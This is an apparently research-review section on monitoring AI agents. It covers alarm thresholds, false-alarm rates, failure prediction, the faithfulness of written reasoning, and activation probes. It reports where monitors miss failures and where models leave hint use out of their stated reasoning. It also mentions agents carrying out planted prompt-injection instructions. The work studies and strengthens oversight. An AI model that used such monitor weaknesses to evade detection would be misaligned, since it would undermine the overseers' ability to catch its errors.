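Translating events into propositions also caused errors. Kekatos and colleagues assigned propositions by searching tool names for keywords. The letters "ack", meant to find acknowledgements, also matched tools for the messaging service Slack, so the monitor counted those calls as approvals. It also counted calls to some read-only tools as approvals or payments. Correcting both mistakes raised detection from 61.6% to 70.1% and lowered false alarms from 31.7% to 29.3% of ordinary runs, without changing the logical formulas. Because they studied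 finished runs, the researchers could not measure how many tasks would have failed if the rules had blocked these actions.

Rules that match the data in the log can be much more precise. In *PrefixGuard*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) wrote five rules for the retail tasks of τ²-Bench. One requires refunds to go to the original payment method or the customer's own gift card. They found violations in 21 of 265 successful runs and 19 of 94 failed ones. In one task, a customer wanted to exchange a pair of boots and return other items from the same order. Two agents broke the same rule by acting on an order whose status no longer allowed it. One processed the return first, which blocked the exchange, and failed. The other made the exchange first and passed. A broken rule is therefore a poor predictor of failure on its own, although it can help in estimating whether a run will fail.

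### From a score to an alarm

Many monitors give each step or run a risk score. The usual measure of their quality is the one that King and colleagues used for detectors and Cho and colleagues for failure prediction, the chance that a random bad case scores higher than a random harmless one. Its name is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, and ties count half:

AUROC = P(S_bad > S_harmless) + ½ · P(S_bad = S_harmless)

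A monitor in use needs a threshold above which it raises an alarm. A high AUROC, which measures only how well the monitor ranks runs, doesn't guarantee that a useful threshold exists. Suppose 6 of 100 harmless runs score higher than every bad run, and the other 94 score lower than every bad run. The AUROC is 0.94. If the operator tolerates false alarms on only 5 of the 100 harmless runs, the threshold has to be above the score of every bad run, so the monitor catches none of them.

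False alarms also add up during a run. If a monitor flags 5% of harmless steps and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a harmless run of ten steps is

1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 40%

If a monitor wrongly flags 5% of harmless steps and its errors are independent, it has a 97% chance of raising at least one false alarm in a harmless run of 66 steps, the average length of the failures in ReplayRCA. To keep false alarms to 5% of ten-step runs, it could flag only about 0.5% of harmless steps. But errors within a run are rarely independent, because an unusual but harmless task may look suspicious at every step. Without independence, a 5% false-alarm rate per step can lead to false alarms in anywhere from 5% to 50% of ten-step runs. The monitor's operator therefore has to measure the rate per run directly.

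When failures are rare, most alarms are false even with a good monitor. Suppose 100 of 10,000 refund runs are bad, and the monitor flags 80% of the bad runs and 5% of the harmless ones. It would then raise 80 correct alarms and 495 false ones.

| | Bad runs | Harmless runs | All runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |
| Flagged | 80 | 495 | 575 |

Only 80 of the 575 flagged runs, about 14%, are bad. Whether this is acceptable depends on the cost of checking a flagged run. If a staff check costs €2, each bad run caught costs about €14, which is worth paying to prevent a loss of €20 but not one of €10. If only 0.5% of harmless runs were flagged, about 62% of flagged runs would be bad.

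### A threshold fixed in advance

A fair test of an alarm fixes the threshold on one set of cases and applies it to new ones. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, did this for probes that read an agent's activations. In one test, on AgentDojo, the monitor predicted whether the agent would carry out a planted instruction it had just read. Gao had the agent attempt each case ten times and counted a false alarm if the monitor flagged any of the harmless attempts.

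One monitor had an AUROC of 0.92, but at the threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate per case, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent had carried out the instruction at least once. At the 10% threshold, it caught four. These figures slightly exaggerate the contrast, because the AUROC compares single attempts and the other figures refer to cases. This was also a secondary monitor in the study, and the test had two fewer positive cases than the minimum of 40 that Gao had set. The main monitor caught only two of the 38 cases at the 5% threshold.

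Thresholds can also allow more false alarms than intended. The main monitors were supposed to flag at most 10% of harmless cases but flagged 18.7% to 20%. A difference between the new cases and those used to set the threshold is a more likely explanation than chance, which would produce the 18.7% result only about 0.2% of the time.

Even without such a difference, a strict threshold requires a fair number of harmless cases. The most cautious choice is to set the threshold at the highest score among m independent harmless cases. If the true false-alarm rate at some threshold is 5%, the chance that all m cases stay below it is 0.95^m. To be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than 5%, this chance must be at most 5%:

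m ≥ log(0.05)/log(0.95) ≈ 58.4

The shop therefore needs at least 59 harmless cases. By the same formula, a limit of 10% requires 29 cases and a limit of 1% requires 299. Ten attempts at the same complaint count as one case, because they aren't independent. Another of Gao's tests had only 23 harmless cases, too few to certify any threshold even at 10%. Gao reported that the monitor abstained, rather than a false-alarm rate of zero, because any monitor that never raises an alarm has that rate.

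Having enough harmless cases limits false alarms but doesn't make the monitor catch more. Some of Gao's monitors did catch most positive cases. At the 5% threshold, those that combined text and activations caught 64% when recognising high-stakes requests and 72% when predicting refusals, with AUROCs of 0.96 and 0.93. In an exploratory test, Gao trained a refusal monitor specifically for low false-alarm rates. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, so a developer choosing by AUROC would have picked the original monitor, even though the new one caught more cases at the 10% threshold (81% instead of 78%) with fewer false alarms.

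### How early a warning comes

An alarm at the last step is of little use, so researchers also measure lead time. Huang and colleagues define the lead for a failed run as

lead = (T − A)/T

where T is the length of the run and A is the step of the first alarm. In one of their examples, the alarm came at step 13 of 20, a lead of 35%. A failed run without an alarm has a lead of zero. The average therefore mixes how early the alarms come with how many failures the monitor misses, and one has to read it together with the share of failures caught. One simple method in their comparison caught every failed run on three benchmarks, but with an average lead of only 4% to 8%.

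Their own monitor, PrefixGuard, is a small neural network that updates its estimate of the risk of failure after every step. It learns only from finished runs and their outcomes. Its developers choose how far ahead it predicts, for example whether the run will fail within three more steps or at any later point.

| Benchmark | Failures caught, three steps ahead | Average lead | Failures caught, any later point | Average lead |
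| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WebArena (websites) | 51% | 4% | 66% | 40% |
| τ²-Bench (customer service) | 100% | 17% | 88% | 55% |
| SkillsBench (mixed tasks) | 74% | 6% | 70% | 56% |
| TerminalBench (command line) | 96% | 22% | 88% | 62% |

A monitor that looks further ahead raises alarms earlier, but on three of the four benchmarks it also misses more failures. The thresholds allowed false alarms on 10% of successful runs, and the actual rates in these eight settings were between 7% and 12%.

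These figures may overstate how well the monitor would work in everyday use, because every test task also appeared in the training data, in different runs. A monitor can therefore learn which tasks usually fail and raise an alarm at the first step of each one. This would give a long lead time even when nothing in the run itself showed that it was going wrong.

### Hard tasks and failing runs

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with two software tasks. An agent solved the easier task in nine of ten attempts and the harder task in one of ten. A predictor that ignores what happens during the runs and gives every attempt at the harder task a higher risk has an AUROC of 0.90. Among attempts at the same task, its AUROC is 0.5, because it gives them all the same score.

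In large collections of runs, nearly all comparisons between a failed and a successful run are between different tasks. In the collections that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues studied, at least 99.93% of these pairs came from different combinations of model and task. They rebuilt Cho and colleagues' failure predictor and got an AUROC of 0.81 on complete SWE-agent runs, close to the original 0.80. After one step the AUROC was 0.57, and it was 0.51 when they compared only runs by the same model on the same task.

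They found the same weakness in other monitors, whose early within-task AUROCs were mostly between 0.50 and 0.55. Predictions improved as the run went on, at least for weaker models. Among SWE-agent runs of at least ten steps, the within-task AUROC rose from 0.51 after one step to 0.60 after ten. For the stronger Qwen3-Coder-480B, it stayed at about 0.50 for 20 steps. Across 17 models on another benchmark, more capable models' failures were harder to predict (a correlation of −0.66), though these models also differ in other ways.

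Testing a monitor after a fixed share of each run, such as the first 25%, can also mislead. That point can't be located until the run has ended, so the run's length leaks into the prediction. With Cho and colleagues' method, the AUROC was 0.63 at the 25% mark, compared with 0.57 at a fixed step where the monitor had received about as much of the run. Predicting from the final length alone gave 0.61.

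Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also asked how good a monitor must be before it is worth stopping runs early and using the saved computation on other tasks. In simulations based on recorded runs, the within-task AUROC had to reach about 0.84 with a generous budget and 0.93 with a tighter one. Knowing which tasks are hard was much more useful. With a budget of two million tokens, choosing tasks by their expected success and token use solved 162 of 500, compared with 53 when every task got its turn. However, the researchers took the token use from runs that a user would not have in advance.

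This requirement applies when the goal is to save computation. A weaker monitor may still be worthwhile for a shop that wants to prevent wrong payments, because a person can check a flagged payment without ending the run. If the shop knows which kinds of complaint are difficult, it could also send all of those to a person before any money moves.

### Learning when a run went wrong

Training a monitor only on run outcomes can mislabel correct steps. In a failed run of 30 steps, the first seven may be correct but still be labelled as failing. In *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals*, Pan, Shen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to find the first serious error that the agent never corrected, and labelled only the steps from there on as failing. With an alarm threshold of 0.5, this reduced false alarms from about 90% to 28% of successful runs. Part of the drop may be due to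 lower scores overall, since fewer steps in the training data are labelled as failing. Comparing the monitors at equal false-alarm rates would be fairer.

Pan and colleagues' combined method caught only 20% of failures when they allowed false alarms on 5% of successful runs, and 41% when they allowed them on 20%. They counted an alarm only if it came after the serious error and before the end of the run. They tested the monitor on tasks it had not been trained on, which is stricter than the test of PrefixGuard, but they chose the alarm thresholds using the same runs they scored. The results would probably be somewhat worse with thresholds fixed in advance, as in Gao's study.

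*AgentForesight* (2026) describes a small model that also learns from the step where the decisive error occurred, as judged by several language models. The small model audits teams of agents while they work, and it located errors more accurately than GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

### Adding up weak signs

Often no single step justifies an alarm, so a monitor that judges each step separately may miss a problem that becomes clear only from several steps together. *When Evidence is Sparse* (2026) reports that a small share of the turns in failed conversations and agent runs had much to do with the failure, and that those turns tended to come late.

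Suppose 1% of runs are bad, so the odds that a run is bad are 1 to 99, and a repeated search is twice as likely in a bad run as in a harmless one. If the searches are independent signs, each one doubles the odds. After three, the odds are 8 to 99, a probability of about 7%. After seven, they are 128 to 99, or 56%. In practice, the searches may share a harmless cause, such as a slow website, and doubling the odds each time then exaggerates the risk. This is one reason to train a monitor on whole runs instead of multiplying fixed weights.

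In one run in Pan and colleagues' study, warning signs built up as the agent tried to set a date in January 2030. At steps 8 and 9 it clicked "Previous Month" instead of opening the list of years. The risk estimated from its visible behaviour, such as repeated actions and error messages, rose to 0.82. A separate estimate, based on asking the agent ten times at each step what it would do next, stayed at about 0.63 until step 11, then jumped to 0.96 when its ten answers included seven different things to click on. The agent kept clicking until it reached its limit of 30 steps. Asking repeatedly gave useful extra information on live websites but no consistent benefit on the other benchmark, and it multiplies the number of model calls.

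### How much warning is enough

How early a warning must come depends on who responds to it. In Kekatos and colleagues' study, the rules fired before the final harmful call in 52% of successful attacks and only at that call in another 18%. When they fired earlier, the median lead was one tool call. A program that checks calls before execution can act within that lead, and could even block the final call itself, but a staff member who takes ten minutes to respond can step in only if the agent waits.

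Intervening earlier isn't always better either. In ReplayRCA, GPT-6.1 Sol lost points as a live supervisor partly because it used its one intervention too soon. For the refund agent, the natural place for a check is just before step 5, when the amount is known and the money is still in the account. The shop could hold every flagged payment until someone compares it with the current policy. With the monitor from the earlier example, this would delay 575 of 10,000 refunds, 495 of them correct.

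## What written reasoning and internal activations add

Most of the monitors described so far use an agent's tool calls and their results. Many models also write reasoning between those calls, and researchers can record the activations that produce each word. The refund agent produces both reasoning and activations before any money moves at step 5.

### What the text between actions reveals

Before paying, the refund agent might write that the policy allows 20% for late deliveries, so €40 is due. This would show a monitor which rule the agent was applying, whereas the payment call contains only the amount. If the agent also wrote that the page looks old, the shop would know that the agent had noticed the problem and carried on.

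Researchers call reasoning faithful if it reflects what led to the action. Unfaithful reasoning may leave out something that influenced the model. In 2025, Chen, Benton and colleagues gave reasoning models hints. When the models relied on a hint, they mentioned it less than 20% of the time, according to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026). Reasoning can also be a justification for a choice the model would have made anyway. *Verify Before You Commit* (2026) cites 2025 work by Barez and colleagues for the warning that an agent's plans and its reasons for using a tool may be such justifications.

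An agent's stated decision predicts its next action much better than its stated reasons do. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, had models play poker in a simulator that has a reference action for every decision. When the models put their decision in an explicit tag, Claude Haiku 4.5 did something else only 0.7% of the time and DeepSeek-Reasoner 1.4%. Extracting the decision from free text instead gave mismatch rates of 22% to 26%, mostly because of extraction errors. The models' decisions followed less reliably from their reasoning. In about a third of Haiku's interpretable errors, the model had estimated the inputs correctly and restated the rule, then drawn a conclusion that contradicted it.

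### Swapping the reasoning

Even if an agent's stated decisions always matched its actions, that would not show that its reasoning led to either. Testing this requires changing the reasoning and seeing whether the actions change.

*Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) does this with two small models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. The agent has to archive every unlocked log file and never touch a locked one. Occasionally, a background job locks an unlocked file or unlocks a locked one, chosen at random, and announces which file changed but not its new state. The agent can always work out the new state from the full history of events, which stays in the prompt.

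Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B broke the rule in 22.8% of its attempts to move or delete a file. With reasoning, the rate was 1.4% to 2.3%. Keeping earlier reasoning in the prompt made little difference in runs of eight steps, but it lowered the rate from 4.6% to 1.7% in runs of 16 steps. Old notes can also lead the agent to break the rule more often. In 75 cases, the agent's last note correctly recorded a file as unlocked, and a later event locked it. When Qwen3-8B had to act without new reasoning, it moved the locked file in 31 cases with its notes in the prompt and in 10 without them.

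The researchers then took 400 saved prompts and varied the text that came just before the command.

| Text before the command | Rule-breaking attempts, Qwen3-8B | Rule-breaking attempts, Qwen3.5-9B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 49% | 40% |
| Dots, as many as the reasoning had tokens | 47% | 40% |
| Reasoning written for another run | 82% | 40% |
| A correct table of all locks and locations | 32% | 16% |
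| The model's own reasoning | 6% | 4% |

Each percentage comes from between 25 and 128 attempts, so small differences mean little, but the advantage of the model's own reasoning is large in both columns. The dots serve as a control, because *Why2Speak* (2026) found that disturbing the format of a model's reasoning alone changes its behaviour. Without this control, a researcher would overestimate how much the content matters.

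In the most direct test, Mouseli and Moayedi wrote pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file was locked, and swapped the reasoning between them. Qwen3-8B never moved the locked file in 114 pairs when it had its own reasoning, but moved it in 43 when given the reasoning written for the unlocked version. The result was similar for Qwen3-8B when a later event had changed the lock, but swapping the reasoning in that version of the test made little difference to Qwen3.5-9B.

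In this task, then, the model usually acts on its written reasoning. This is compatible with the experiments on hints, because a model can act on its written conclusion even when something it never mentioned influenced that conclusion. For example, the refund agent might pay €40 because it wrote "€40", after choosing the generous reading of an unclear policy because the customer was angry.

### When the choice settles

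A monitor that relies on the written reasoning may detect a decision late. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, walk through a grid, pick up a key and open a door. They interrupted its reasoning at many points and forced it to choose a move at once. The move it chose typically stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. The model stated its choice explicitly in 753 decisions, and in all but one its preference had settled before the statement, by a median of 523 tokens.

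A live monitor can't use this directly, because nobody can tell that a preference has settled until the reasoning is over. The preferred move changed six times on average before it settled. The written reasoning also continued to affect the choice. Even when the model had given its eventual move a probability of at least 0.95, adding a sentence that called its second choice correct changed the preferred move in 62.5% of cases. Adding a neutral sentence changed it in 9.6% of all cases.

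### Training a probe on the steps of a run

A model processes text in layers, and each token has several thousand activations at every layer. The probes on judging models read these activations at the end of each logged step. A probe on the agent itself can read them just before each action.

For the refund agent, a shop could record the activations just after the model reads the policy page in 1,000 runs, and label each recording by whether the page was current. If a probe trained on 800 runs can tell current pages from outdated ones in the other 200, that information is decodable at that point. Testing the same probe just before the payment would show whether the information is still there in the same form. All steps of a run have to go into the same set, either training or test, because they share most of their text. The shop would also need some outdated pages with a rate of 10% or less,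 because otherwise the probe could learn to recognise "20%" instead.

### A map and a plan in a grid world

Okcu and colleagues took their set-up from Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), whose *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* examines what GPT-OSS-20B represents while it navigates a grid to reach a goal. The model receives the whole grid as text and makes one move at a time. The researchers recorded activations just before the model began to reason and just after it finished.

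The first probe receives the activations and a cell's coordinates, and predicts whether the cell contains the agent, the goal, a wall or nothing. A small neural network got about 70% of the cells right, and up to 75.7% on grids of 11 by 11. A linear probe got only 39.1% on those grids. The decoded map is blurred. It usually includes the true positions of the agent and the goal but also marks neighbouring cells, and it places walls poorly. The map's accuracy fell from about 75% before reasoning to 60% after it.

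On average, 58% of the agent's bad moves would have been good ones on the decoded map, and Arghal and colleagues attribute these to a faulty picture of the grid. That figure needs to be compared with the rate expected by chance, because in an open grid two of the four moves often lead towards the goal, so a bad move can easily fit a wrong map. Overall, the agent's moves fitted the true grid better than the decoded one (about 87% against 82.5%).

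A second probe predicts the agent's next ten moves all at once, so it can't work out later moves from its own earlier guesses.

| Moves predicted correctly in a row | Before reasoning | After reasoning | Random guessing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First move | 41.5% | 66.5% | 25% |
| First five moves | 7.3% | lower | 0.1% |
| First seven moves | 3.8% | lower | 0.006% |

The agent's next four moves were easier to decode from activations after the reasoning, while moves from the fifth on were easier to decode from activations before it. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the model's representations from the surroundings and the longer route towards the immediate choice. The evidence for a long plan is thin because the baseline is weak. Agents often walk in a straight line, so a probe that always predicted five identical moves would probably beat random guessing.

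When Okcu and colleagues forced the model to answer at the end of its reasoning, the answer matched the agent's actual move in all 1,276 decisions, so the 66% also doesn't measure how firmly the model has decided. If a monitor is only used to identify the next move, waiting for the model to write it would work better.

### Labelling steps by how their futures turn out

In a grid, a program can calculate the correct label for every cell. It is harder to say whether a step halfway through a science experiment was going well. Kaur, Padhi and colleagues (2026), in *From Actions to Understanding*, let the agent continue from each step N times and averaged the final rewards R_1 to R_N:

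r_t = (R_1 + … + R_N)/N

They trained Llama-2-7B, a model from 2023, on expert runs in two text-based worlds. In ScienceWorld the agent carries out school experiments, and in ALFWorld it does household chores.

To turn the average reward into a label, they used conformal prediction, a statistical method that limits how often the labels are wrong. It compares the step with calibration steps that already count as successful or failing:

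p_s = (successful calibration steps with a reward of r_t or less + 1)/(all successful calibration steps + 1)

A small p_s means that the step's reward would be unusually low for a successful step. The corresponding value for failing steps, p_f, counts rewards of r_t or more. Suppose there are 99 calibration steps of each kind. If four successful steps scored as low as the new step, p_s is 5/100. If 39 failing steps scored as high, p_f is 40/100. With a threshold of 0.1 for both values, the new step's reward is too low for a successful step but normal for a failing one, so the step is labelled "failing". A step that fits both groups, or neither, gets no label. If new steps resemble the calibration steps, at most 10% of successful steps and at most 10% of failing steps get the wrong label.

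Kaur and colleagues then trained a separate linear probe for each layer and each step number from 2 to 10. In ScienceWorld, the probes' accuracy was 83% to 100% on familiar kinds of task and mostly 73% to 100% on new kinds, with one result of 50%. In ALFWorld, their accuracy was 60% to 95%.

These high figures are less informative than they look. All the ALFWorld accuracies are multiples of 5%, so there may be as few as 20 test cases per step. The tables don't give the share of successful steps, so one can't tell how much better a probe does than always guessing the more common label. A probe could also score well by recognising easy tasks, as some failure monitors do, because continuations of an easy task succeed from almost any step.

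The researchers also tried to improve the agent by adding the difference between successful and failing activations at step 3. Accuracy rose by 1.1%, compared with 6.8% from further training, so the experiment is weak evidence that this difference controls what the agent does.

### Failed runs with unusual activations

A monitor can do without failure labels altogether if it measures how far a run departs from successful ones. Naagarajan and Streif tested this on SILENT-Bench with the agent's own activations, not those of a model that judges the log afterwards. They recorded the activations before each action and calculated the average μ_i and standard deviation σ_i of every activation over the successful runs. With d activations, the score of a step is

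z_t = √( (1/d) · Σ ((h_i − μ_i)/σ_i)² )

where h_i is the step's value for activation i. The score of a run is its highest step score. The test covered 660 customer-service runs by Llama-3.1-8B, of which only 64 succeeded. In the table, 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Signal | AUROC, all runs | Airline | Retail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Activations | 0.787 | 0.783 | 0.794 |
| Number of steps | 0.716 | 0.769 | 0.585 |
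| Transcript length | 0.640 | 0.740 | 0.456 |
| Distance from the text of successful runs | 0.551 | 0.694 | 0.612 |
| A 24-billion-parameter model as judge | 0.433 | 0.417 | 0.521 |

On the airline tasks, counting steps worked almost as well as reading activations. Reading activations gave a clear gain on the retail tasks, where failed runs were not noticeably longer. Length also contributes to the activation score, because a longer run has more chances to contain an unusual step. When the researchers statistically controlled for length, the score's AUROC fell to 0.679.

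The text comparison's score depends heavily on which model plays the customer. With the agent's settings unchanged, it was 0.805 with GPT-4o as the customer and 0.547 with an open model, while the activation score stayed around 0.8. The 0.551 in the table is therefore a poor estimate of how well text similarity works elsewhere.

Many failed runs contain a visible sign of trouble, such as a tool error. Naagarajan and Streif also tested 73 failures without tool errors against 62 successes. The activations had an AUROC of 0.624 (95% interval 0.523 to 0.720). The refund run is also a failure without a tool error. A shop could use such a score to decide which runs to review first, but couldn't rely on it to stop a payment. The shop would also have to collect new successful runs whenever it changed the agent, because the old averages would no longer apply.

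### Sparse autoencoders and the need for a tool

An alarm based on thousands of activations is hard for an investigator to interpret, because a single activation usually takes part in many unrelated computations. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites the activations as a much longer list of features, nearly all of which are zero for any given text. It is trained to reconstruct the original activations from the few nonzero features. A person or a language model can then label a feature by looking at the texts in which it is strongest.

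In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026) used a probe on such features to predict whether an agent's next step requires a tool, using recorded runs in which the correct next action is known. The probe was right on 75.3% of new steps with GPT-OSS-20B and 71.4% with Gemma 3 27B, while always guessing the more common answer would have scored about 51%. In a replay, GPT-OSS-20B skipped about a third of the tool calls it should have made, and the probe had predicted that a tool was needed in roughly 75% of those cases. That is about its usual rate for steps that need a tool, so the signal was no weaker when the model skipped the call.

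It is less clear what the probe detects. For GPT-OSS-20B, the most predictive features respond to numbers, mathematical expressions and formal language. The probe may partly be detecting requests that tend to need a tool, such as questions about a balance sheet, rather than a decision by the model.

A second probe sorted tool calls into low, medium and high risk with 90.3% accuracy for GPT-OSS-20B. Always answering "low" would have scored 88.8%, because 876 of the 987 calls were low-risk. A more useful measure is that the probe found 49 of the 69 high-risk calls.

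Probes on the raw activations were more accurate than probes on the sparse features when tested on new steps from the same data. Tatsat and Shater still prefer the sparse features because an auditor can inspect them. They also set the ten most important features to zero, which reversed the probe's answer in 4 of 10 cases for GPT-OSS-20B. This confirms which features the probe relies on, but not whether the model uses them, because the researchers changed only the probe's input and not the model's own computation.

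### Information the model has but doesn't use

In the file task, Mouseli and Moayedi gave the agent a correct table of all locks immediately before its command. Both models then answered questions about the locks almost perfectly, but when they had to act without reasoning, 32% of Qwen3-8B's attempts and 16% of Qwen3.5-9B's still broke the rule. Okcu and colleagues describe three cases in which the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way, then walked into it. So even if a probe found "this policy is out of date" in the refund agent's activations, the agent might still compute 20%.

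A better test is to change the activations and see whether the action changes. Okcu and colleagues could predict how decided the model was from the last 12 tokens of its reasoning (a correlation of 0.77). But when they pushed the activations there towards a particular move, the model chose it in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as after an equally large push in a random direction. Even replacing all the activations of those 12 tokens at one layer with those from another decision redirected only 20.8% of moves. Arghal and colleagues likewise found that editing a single layer didn't affect the moves and that they had to change all layers at once.

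If editing a piece of information in a model's activations doesn't change the agent's action, the model may still be using that information, because the edit may have missed copies at other tokens or layers.

Mouseli and Moayedi found that a model's answer about a fact and its action can also depend on activations at different positions in the input. They took activations from a history in which a file was locked and copied them into a history in which it was unlocked. In the middle layers, the answer to "is the file locked?" depended mostly on the activations at the words of the question, while the choice of command depended more on the activations at the earlier history. Asking an agent what it believes may therefore reveal little about the basis for its next action.

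### Letting the run continue after an edit

Most of these experiments examine a single decision, but in a run a changed action also changes the history for the next step.

Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, compared whole runs with and without messages between agents. Pairs of agents played ten rounds of games such as the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. Agents changed their action between rounds 63.8% of the time without messages, and 18.9% of the time when they could exchange one non-binding sentence before each round.

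To find out what inside the model this steadiness depends on, the researchers compared activations after messages about mutual benefit with activations after self-interested ones. The average difference, scaled to length 1, gives a direction d. They then removed the part of the activations h that lies along d every time an agent chose an action:

h′ = h − (h · d) d

The agents continued from their changed actions, writing new messages as usual. This is a closed-loop ablation, which means that a component is removed and each altered action feeds into the next round. In the prisoner's dilemma, removing the direction at layer 22 of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model raised switching from 6% to 70%. In Falcon 3 7B, removing it at layer 20 raised switching by 58 percentage points.

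A test of single decisions would have missed the problem. After the edit, Qwen still strongly favoured one action in each round, with an average uncertainty about equal to a 97% preference, but the favoured action kept changing between rounds.

The experiment shows that the agents' steadiness depends on something the edit removed, but it doesn't show that this direction is special, because Lorè and colleagues didn't remove random directions for comparison and the two kinds of message also favoured different actions. Strengthening a trace of "out of date" in the refund agent would also need a comparison with random edits, because many runs continued to the payment after random edits of the same size, and many did so with no edit.

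Nearly all of this research uses open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters, because researchers need access to the activations. Nearly all of it also uses tasks simple enough to have a known right answer. It is uncertain how much of this research applies to the much larger models that now work for hours on software.

### Why activations can help without adding information

Activations may seem to offer a view of something the transcript hides. Gao argues that in principle they can't, as long as the monitor has everything the model received. Let O be that full input and A the activations. A fixed model computes its activations from the input, so A = f(O). Any rule g that a monitor applies to the activations can then be written as a rule applied to the input:

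g(A) = g(f(O))

An ideal monitor with the full text could therefore do everything that a monitor with the activations can. If Y is whatever the monitor is used to predict, then I(Y; A | O) = 0, meaning that once the text O is known, the activations A contain no further information about Y.

The argument fails if the monitor has less text than the model had. For example, if a provider withholds the reasoning or the log contains a shortened tool result, the activations may hold information that is missing from the monitor's text.

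Even with the full text, a real monitor has limited examples and computing power. A list of 10,000 payments contains their total, but someone with only five seconds is better off being given the total. The agent's model has already processed the text, and a probe on its activations can reuse the result. Recording activations added little delay in Gao's measurements with a 7-billion-parameter model. Recording one layer caused no measurable delay for single requests and slowed batches of eight by 0.067%, not counting the probe itself.

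Adding activations to a text-based monitor helps on some tasks but not others. In Gao's tests at the 5% threshold, it raised the share of cases caught by 26 percentage points for high-stakes requests and by 11 for refusals. But for predicting whether an agent would carry out a planted instruction, it brought no improvement over a text-based monitor that included forecasts from a 14-billion-parameter model.

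If nothing in the refund run's prompt shows that the policy is outdated, the activations can't show it either, so probes have the same limit here as any other monitor.
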